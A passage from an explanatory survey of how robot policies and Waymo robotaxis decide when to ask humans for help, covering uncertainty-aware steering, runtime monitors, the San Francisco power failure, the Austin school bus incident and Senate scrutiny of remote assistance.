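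The results also depend on the progress model. When Li and colleagues replaced Robometer with RynnValue-4B, the final success rate fell from 80% to 70% for stacking and from 40% to 25% for the marker. The return on human effort was similar.

### Calling before or after the mistake

A progress trigger reacts only once something has gone wrong. If a robot drops a glass, the estimate falls after the glass has hit the floor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method where the risk is high or recovery is difficult. The estimate may also miss safety problems that don't affect the task. If a robot knocked over a vase while stacking blocks, its progress estimate might keep rising. The camera also can't show everything that matters. Gao and colleagues point out that an image may reveal an object's shape but not its mass, its friction or whether the gripper is actually holding it.

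Uncertainty can trigger a call earlier than task progress can. In the drawer experiment, the robot called before it had opened the wrong drawer, when a progress model would not have detected a problem. By Reward-DAgger's measure of accuracy, such a call is an error if the robot would have succeeded alone. An unnecessary call takes up four steps of a person's time in the scheme of He and colleagues, but the rest of the attempt in the Reward-DAgger experiments. Frequent false alarms are therefore a stronger objection to uncertainty triggers when each call leads to a long takeover.

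Uncertainty can also be useful after a robot has failed. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues let the robot finish its attempt. If it fails, the software finds the three moments when the policy was most uncertain, and a person corrects short clips around those moments in virtual reality. Successful attempts produce no requests, and nobody has to watch whole recordings. But the method can only improve the next policy, since the failure has already happened.

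*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system in which a person steps in earlier. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path as coloured trails in the room. The preview covers 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and refreshes every half second. When the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it. The policy keeps producing plans during the takeover, and the software pairs each rejected plan with what the robot did under the operator's control. The policy is then trained to prefer the operator's actions to the rejected plans.

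After five episodes of corrections per condition, a diffusion policy trained with PHIL succeeded in an average of 70.3% of trials on four real tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, in which the operator had no preview. For a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the timing of the corrections and the training method, so Jiang and colleagues also varied these separately, using the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

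| Corrections in the training data | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | Learning preferences (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three episodes without and two with | 52% | 12% |

The policy started at 16%. Earlier intervention made little difference when the policy copied the corrections, but a large difference when it learned preferences. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well as PHIL, which suggests that the recoveries in late corrections are useful too.

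However, policies trained by copying corrections made without the preview performed 214 unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing off and trying again when nothing had gone wrong, in 120 successful attempts. Policies trained on corrections made with the preview performed 21.

PHIL is human-gated, so the operator has to watch the preview constantly. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is easier than guessing what the robot will do next, but they did not measure the operator's workload. A robot-gated version would need software that can predict when a planned path will end badly. Li and colleagues propose giving Reward-DAgger this ability by adding a world model, which predicts the outcome of an action.

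## Uncertainty-aware policy steering: act, ask a question or hand over control

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy introduce uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which uses a world model to decide when a robot needs help and what kind. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup into one of two bins. If it can't tell which bin the user means, it should ask, but if every movement the policy proposes would knock the cup over, a person has to take over. KnowNo can only ask questions, and the gates in the DAgger family can only request a takeover, even when one word from the user would be enough.

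### From ten movements to a multiple-choice question

UPS leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among the movements it proposes, which is called steering. The policy in the experiments is a diffusion policy that works from camera images and never receives the user's instruction, so without steering it may well put the cup in the wrong bin. Before each phase of the task, such as grasping or placing the cup, the system goes through these steps:

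1. The policy proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the camera images that would follow.
3. The policy continues from the last predicted image, and so on until the software has an imagined version of the whole phase. It does this for ten candidates in parallel.
4. A vision-language model describes the end of each candidate in a sentence, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin".
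5. The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
6. A second vision-language model estimates how likely each option is to be the right one.
7. The software removes the options below a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction, as in KnowNo.

The software has to predict the whole phase because the policy plans only a short way ahead, and the candidates often look alike after so little movement.

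If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question, the model rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and the software checks the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over. It then starts a randomly chosen candidate movement, and the person corrects it.

### Three requests for the same robot

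One of the tasks is to insert a table leg into a tabletop with four holes. The demonstrations covered only the two back holes. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with three instructions and these probabilities:

| Option | "The hole in the back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side hole" | "The front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to insert the leg | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| It inserts the leg in the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
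| It inserts the leg in the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.3, for instance, the robot acts on the first instruction. On the second it asks whether the user means left or right, and on the third it requests a takeover.

The rule handles one case badly. If a movement and "none of the above" both remain as options after a clear instruction, the robot is uncertain about its own ability, not about what the user wants. It still asks a question, although the user may have nothing to add.

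### Calibrating the model and the policy together

The calibration examples contain the options that this policy produces. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction for each task, half of them ambiguous. The software generated the options, and a person marked every correct one, or "none of the above" if none fitted. In the placing phase of the cup task, none fitted for 10 of the 40 clear instructions. The threshold therefore depends on both what the policy can do and how well the model judges the options.

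When several options are acceptable, UPS calibrates on the one with the lowest probability, whereas KnowNo uses the highest. This keeps all the acceptable options in the prediction set at the guaranteed rate. A robot told to put the cup in a bin should then ask which one instead of guessing. The method can also lead to unnecessary questions, since the ambiguous instructions include "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", which the robot could follow by choosing any bin.

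The target was 85% coverage. With 80 examples instead of KnowNo's 400, actual coverage varies about twice as much from one calibration set to another.

KnowNo uses the probabilities of the answer letters, but UPS has the model write its estimates out as numbers. With letter probabilities, the model often favoured particular options, and correct ones dropped out. The written numbers were overconfident too when the model judged the options directly, so UPS splits the judgement in two. The model first lists what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then rates the options separately for each meaning:

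P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) · P(meaning | instruction)

Suppose all ten candidates end in the back right hole, and the user has asked for the hole on the dominant-hand side. The model is likely to be almost certain of the right hole if asked directly. With the split, it might put the probability that the user is left-handed at 0.1. If "none of the above" has a probability of 0.95 for a left-handed user and 0.02 for a right-handed one, its total probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.11.

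With these estimates, UPS reached its coverage target with fewer unnecessary questions than the alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before it gave its numbers worked badly, because it then rated almost everything as ambiguous and the robot asked a question nearly every time.

### Learning a correction from each takeover

During a takeover, the policy keeps computing actions while the person steers. At every step, the software records

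residual = person's action − policy's action

If the policy would move the gripper 2 cm forward and the person moves it 1 cm forward and 1 cm left, the residual, or difference between the two movements, is 1 cm back and 1 cm left. One network, the residual policy, learns to predict the residual from the camera images, the arm's position and the policy's action. A second network learns to recognise the steps at which a person was steering. When the robot works alone again, the software adds the predicted residual to the policy's action whenever the second network predicts a correction.

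The original policy is unchanged, and only five of the ten candidates use the corrections. If the residual policy pushes every movement towards the left bin, the other five can still reach the right-hand bin. The world model predicts the outcomes of all ten, so the software can reject a bad correction before the robot moves. Because the corrected policy produces different candidates, UPS has to be recalibrated after training. The intervention figures below don't include the work of recalibration.

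### Success after learning

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a simulated task, placing a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right, and on a real arm with the cup and the table leg. Each task had 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. Forewarn, an earlier method, steers with a world model and a vision-language model but without calibration. For HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger, the researchers trained residual policies on as many takeovers as for UPS. The table shows success rates:

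| Method | Nut: clear | Nut: ambiguous | Cup: clear | Cup: ambiguous | Table leg: clear | Table leg: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 45% | 25% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 45% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| HG-DAgger | 60% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 30% | 40% |
| Forewarn | 65% | 25% | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| UPS before learning | 60% | 55% | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
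| UPS after learning | 70% | 65% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Each attempt counts for five percentage points. On clear instructions, UPS before learning and Forewarn differed by at most one success. On ambiguous instructions, UPS succeeded three more times than Forewarn in each real task and six more times in simulation. The appendix lists Forewarn's success rate in that simulation as 0% instead of 25%. Learning from takeovers then added one to three successes for UPS in every column.

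The comparison with the two DAgger methods is weaker evidence about when to call a person, because their policies act without steering and so can follow an instruction only by luck. Forewarn, which did not learn from takeovers, still beat both on clear instructions in all three tasks. Comparing the gates would require steering all the trained policies in the same way.

### Did the robot choose the right kind of help?

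For the cup task, the appendix also breaks down the robot's decisions. An attempt in which the robot asked a question and then put the cup in the right bin counts as completed. These are the counts out of 20:

| Instructions and method | Completed | Rightly asked for help | Acted and failed | Asked for help unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, Forewarn | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear, UPS before learning | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
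| Clear, UPS after learning | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, Forewarn | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Ambiguous, UPS before learning | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, UPS after learning | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Calibration and questions cut missed hazards (the third column of counts) from ten to three in 40 attempts. After learning, the number rose to six. The robot completed more tasks, but it no longer asked for help in any of the attempts it failed. In simulation, missed hazards fell from six to four after learning, so the increase with the cup may be due to chance.

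The researchers also measured how much of each attempt needed human input:

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Table leg | 5% | 6% | 26% |

UPS needed the least human effort, though its lead over HG-DAgger with the table leg was small. HG-DAgger's figures leave out the time the supervisor spent watching, but the measure also counts a question as a single time step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering. For a user who has to stop other work to answer, switching tasks alone can take much longer than that.

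### Monitors that look ten steps ahead

UPS checks its options only two or three times per attempt. If the cup slips out of the gripper between two checks, the robot can't call for help until the next check. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) had already used a learned model to monitor a robot continuously. They built on Sirius, which needs constant supervision.

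Their model doesn't predict images. A network compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts how these numbers change after each action. The policy works from the same numbers, so the software can alternate between the two and simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It then makes two checks:

- If the predicted states are on average too far from the nearest demonstrated ones, the robot calls a person.
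- Otherwise, a classifier scores the predicted states for signs of failure. The robot calls if the average score exceeds 0.6 at five of the last ten steps.

The classifier learns from moments just before a person stepped in, which Liu and colleagues treat as failures. ThriftyDAgger's risk network needs examples of real failures, but one round of full supervision is enough to train this classifier.

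Success rates with a person on call were higher than with ThriftyDAgger for about the same number of interventions:

| Task | Liu and colleagues: round 2 | Round 3 | ThriftyDAgger: round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods | 83.5% | 92.5% | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly | 80.0% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

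ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success tended to rise as the robot got further into the task, so a fixed threshold caused false alarms at the start and missed hazards near the end.

Liu and colleagues also had a person watch complete attempts and compared the person's interventions with the monitor's warnings. They divided the number of steps that both had flagged by the number that at least one had flagged. The monitor scored between 0.205 and 0.317, compared with 0.044 to 0.197 for ThriftyDAgger. If the person and the monitor each flagged 100 steps, a score of 0.317 would mean that they had 48 steps in common, and 0.205 would mean 34. This agreement is weak, but a useful warning that comes shortly before the person would have stepped in lowers the score. Each task had only one human judge.

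A 2024 version for robot fleets uses one world model for many tasks and relaxes its threshold for unfamiliar states as the robots need fewer interventions. Over three rounds on ten real tasks, the autonomous success rate rose from 25% to 71.5%. With people on call, the success rate in the last round was 96.3%. The reported return on human effort implies that people were involved in roughly 37% of the steps in the second round and 24% in the third. In simulation, the policy improved less, from 27.2% to 40.3%, and people were still needed for about 38% of the steps in the third round.

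Yuan and colleagues object that such monitors usually judge a single planned movement. The robot may then call a person even though the policy could have found another way. UPS requests a takeover only if all ten candidates look unsuitable, which makes this kind of false alarm rarer but doesn't rule it out. If the policy gets a movement right one time in ten, all ten candidates will be wrong about 35% of the time.

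### When the predicted outcome is wrong

The guarantee in UPS holds only if the descriptions match what would really happen. Suppose the world model predicts that the cup will land in the left bin, but it would actually catch on the rim. The vision-language model then selects this movement with high confidence, and the robot fails without calling for help. As with a mislabelled bowl in KnowNo, the conformal threshold can't detect this error. If one predicted success in ten failed in reality, independently of the model's other mistakes, 85% coverage would leave a success rate of about 77%.

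Such errors are most likely where small differences matter. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success rates with the nut and the table leg to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. In simulation, their world model used 64-by-64-pixel images, in which a nut slightly off the peg may look much like one that fits. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with MoMaRT, an older monitor that raises an alarm when a network can't reproduce the camera image well. In tight insertions, success and failure differed by only a few pixels, and MoMaRT missed many failures.

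Errors can also build up during the prediction. The policy plans its next actions from a predicted image, so a small error in that image can lead to actions the robot would not take in reality, and these lead to further wrong images. This resembles the compounding error of behaviour cloning, but it happens in the imagined attempt.

The description can be wrong even if the predicted images are right. For the cup, the prompt gives the vision-language model the rule that a grasp has succeeded if the wrist camera's image shows only part of the rim, and failed if it shows the full circle. Someone has to write such a rule for each new task, and it may stop working if the camera moves.

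A world model may also predict success too often if its training data contains few failures. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on 250 of the policy's own attempts per real task, in addition to the 100 demonstrations. Robohub's *interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* describes a newer model whose developers say it is not biased towards success or failure and can show a mug slipping out of the gripper.

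A gate that averages predictions can miss a hazard even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose a robot would drop a part in 50 of Liu and colleagues' 200 simulated futures, and the classifier scores those 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25, below the 0.6 threshold, so the robot continues despite a one-in-four chance of failure. UPS predicts only one outcome per candidate, so it can't represent that chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest including the world model's uncertainty in future versions.

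In the tasks Liu and colleagues chose, a person could fairly easily undo a mistake by remote control, so a late call for help often still saved the attempt. They leave to future work faster-moving tasks, where a robot has less time to recover from a wrong prediction.

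## Waymo: requests for remote assistance on public roads

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, and they gave more than 400,000 rides a week with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people worldwide were on duty at any time to respond to the cars' requests for help.

### How a car asks and what an agent can do

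Waymo calls these people remote assistance agents. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car may ask which lane they close off. Waymo added more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. Together, the two documents describe these steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request.
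2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a certain lane or proposes a path.
5. The car compares the advice with its own information and follows or rejects it. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

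While it waits for a remote agent, the car keeps making its own decisions. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

These requests are clarifying questions, like KnowNo's, and the agent who answers them can't steer, brake or accelerate the car. The closest thing to a takeover is a tool for cars that have stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, which lets a specially trained agent move the car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo told Markey that it had never used this tool outside training.

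Remote agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a request, which is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo says the system isn't meant for that. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, in front of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph, or about 7.6 metres per second. The car braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

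### An unpublished trigger

Waymo has not published the rule that decides when a car sends a request, so outsiders cannot tell whether it matches EnsembleDAgger, KnowNo or any other published algorithm. In the letter to Markey, Waymo says only that a car sends a request when more context might help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so low confidence is not the only trigger. Waymo also describes its checks at dark traffic lights as protocols from its early deployment, which suggests that engineers wrote at least some of the triggers as rules for particular situations.

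Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, but its staffing figures limit how much time agents can spend on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the average could be anywhere from almost none to three or four requests per ride.

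### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first asks an agent to confirm that it may cross. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explains that the cars are designed to wait for the answer. It gives this sequence of events:

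| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars cope without notable problems. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

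The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages, which California defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. It did not say how many requests the cars had sent or how long they waited for answers.

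The city's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably refers to the number of stops, since it can't be the number of cars if only 829 were in the area. The summary's count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's figures, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

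The same surge slowed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, making it harder for them to get help moving stalled cars. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo's timeline supports this criticism to some extent, since rides continued for almost an hour after the surge began.

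However, the software is designed to make a car wait for an answer. The letter to Markey says that a Waymo car can find a place to pull over if it loses its connection to the agents. In San Francisco the agents could still answer, but their answers came late, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale, which means that the car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

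### Many requests with one cause

The queueing calculation for Fleet-DAgger assumed that robots run into trouble independently. A power failure breaks this assumption, as an invented example with 800 cars and ten agents shows. Normally, each car drives an average of an hour between requests, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer one, so between six and seven agents are busy. In five minutes, the agents receive about 66 requests, give or take about eight, and can answer 100, so chance alone will almost never overwhelm them.

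Then the lights go out, and each car drives for only ten minutes between requests. At first, about 80 requests arrive per minute, but the agents can answer only 20. The queue grows until so many cars are stopped that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. In each 40-minute cycle, a car then drives for ten minutes, waits for 29.5 and gets help for half a minute, so about 590 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment.

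Avoiding the queue would take nearly 40 agents. But if such a failure lasts six hours and happens once a year, it raises the average number of busy agents over the year by only about 0.02, so a company that plans its staff from average demand would not see the need for them. Sharing agents among more cities evens out independent requests, but hundreds of cars at dark traffic signals request help at the same time. Sharing would solve this problem only if the other cities had enough idle agents at that moment.

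Robotaxis waiting for help on a road can also create more work by blocking other cars. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the jams. The car at the front may then need an answer before the ones behind it can move, even if its request arrived later. Before Waymo had explained the event, Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog but not this explanation. At the hearing, it said it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

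Other companies have described different plans for overload. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. The truck company Aurora wrote that it requires its trucks to stay safe when nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. In their letters, neither company reported a test on the scale of the San Francisco power failure.

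Waymo's main remedy is to let its staff mark a whole region as blacked out, since requests with the same cause often have the same answer. The cars there receive this information and send fewer requests about dark signals, so one decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. An alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and says it is adapting them to its present scale.

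Most of these confirmations were probably false alarms, as defined for the other gates, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals and usually crossed safely. But reducing requests also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. If a car in a marked region mistakes a working red light for a dark one, it may now be less likely to request confirmation. Waymo has not published data on how the change affected such errors.

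### A wrong answer in Austin

A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, requested remote assistance and received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, gives a preliminary account of the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The road has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between them. The morning was clear and dry.

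An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

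The gate worked as intended, since the car was uncertain about the one fact that mattered, stopped, and asked about it. The failure occurred because the agent answered incorrectly. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover such errors because it assumes that the user answers truthfully. A count of missed hazards that included only situations without a call would omit this event.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on a Senate inquiry into remote assistance, raises the questions of whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent worked in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's overseas centres. A slow connection also seems unlikely to explain the answer, because Waymo's typical delay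 within the US is 150 milliseconds and the bus still had its stop arms out after the answer had arrived. The agent may have looked at the wrong part of the scene, had a poor view or pressed the wrong button, but the published facts don't show which.

Markey's office also sees the event as a reason to doubt the claim, made by all seven companies in its inquiry, that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car is best able to reject advice when its sensors contradict it. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had spotted a cyclist about to cross that path. In Austin, the car had asked because it could not answer the question itself, so it had less reason to reject the answer.

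In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) had already disputed Waymo's claim that the car is always responsible for its own driving. He argues that a car is not really in autonomous mode while it is asking a person for help. The software was still driving in Austin in a legal or technical sense, since it could have kept the car where it was. But the car set off just after the agent's one-word answer, and Waymo has not explained what else, if anything, contributed to the car's decision to move.

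A car could require a second agent to confirm a "No", since a wrong "No" can endanger a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait a little longer than necessary. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake, much as networks trained on the same demonstrations do. A second opinion would also add to the workload during a surge.

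Waymo told Markey that it measures agents by how correctly and quickly they answer, and that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and needs more training to regain it. It did not give an error rate.

### The earlier school bus passings

By the time Waymo announced a recall in December 2025, the Austin school district had counted at least 19 cases that school year in which a Waymo car broke the law by driving past a stopped school bus. The recall was a software update that the cars had already received. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

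From outside, this looks just like the 12 January event, but Waymo attributed it to a software fault, not a wrong answer from an agent. It is unclear whether any of the earlier cars had asked an agent first. If some had, the agents would be part of the problem, and updating the driving software alone might not solve it. The NTSB also does not mention a request in the 14 January incident, in which a car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

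The passings continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 by late January. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, while the latest published figure for Waymo's whole fleet is still the 3,000 from February.

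NHTSA also intends to find out what caused the later incidents, so it may establish whether agents were involved in any others. The NTSB's findings will take longer. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave an estimate of 12 to 14 months from January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months. He adds that the board can only recommend changes, while NHTSA's investigations can lead to mandatory recalls.

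### What companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance and how often the human input changed a vehicle's driving plan. All seven declined to say how often their agents step in. They gave more information about where the agents work and about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent:

| Company | Where agents work | One-way latency |
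|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its agents drive a car remotely, as a last resort and at up to 10 mph. Waymo is the only one with agents overseas, who make up about half of its total. They need a licence valid in the Philippines but don't need an American one, and Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. A US team handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police.

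Markey's office argues that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests without an answer. That is a fair objection to counting requests alone, but Markey also asked what share of requests changed the driving plan, which would have addressed it. Waymo withheld both figures as trade secrets, along with its ratio of agents to vehicles. The published totals imply about 43 cars per agent, but they don't show how many cars are on the road at once or how many agents can answer a particular type of question.

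Motional gave a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show how much less help its cars need overall. Motional also said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo refused to say whether its own had, citing confidentiality, two weeks before the NTSB published its account of the exchange in Austin.

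The inquiry's report discusses latency at length. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has found the corresponding limit for remote assistance. The two events suggest that other delays and errors matter more than latency. The shortest stop in Waymo's San Francisco count lasted 120 seconds, 800 times the company's typical latency within the US. Markey had asked for the worst-case time until a person responds, which would include time in the queue, but Waymo gave only the average, a few seconds.

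### Rules for remote assistance

No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Companies instead voluntarily follow a best-practice guide from an industry consortium. In 2025, Waymo had an outside organisation, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against this guide. The audit covered training and daily operations and confirmed that they followed the guide, but the surge in San Francisco and the wrong answer in Austin both came within the next few months.

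Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for agents' location and qualifications, latency and reporting. Limits on location and latency would not have prevented the error in Austin, where the agent was in the US. Reporting could help more if it covered how often cars request help, how long they wait and how often the answers are wrong.

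California already requires robotaxi companies to report stops of 120 seconds or more. Waymo claims confidentiality for this information in its quarterly reports, but it voluntarily published the figure of 1,593 for the power failure.
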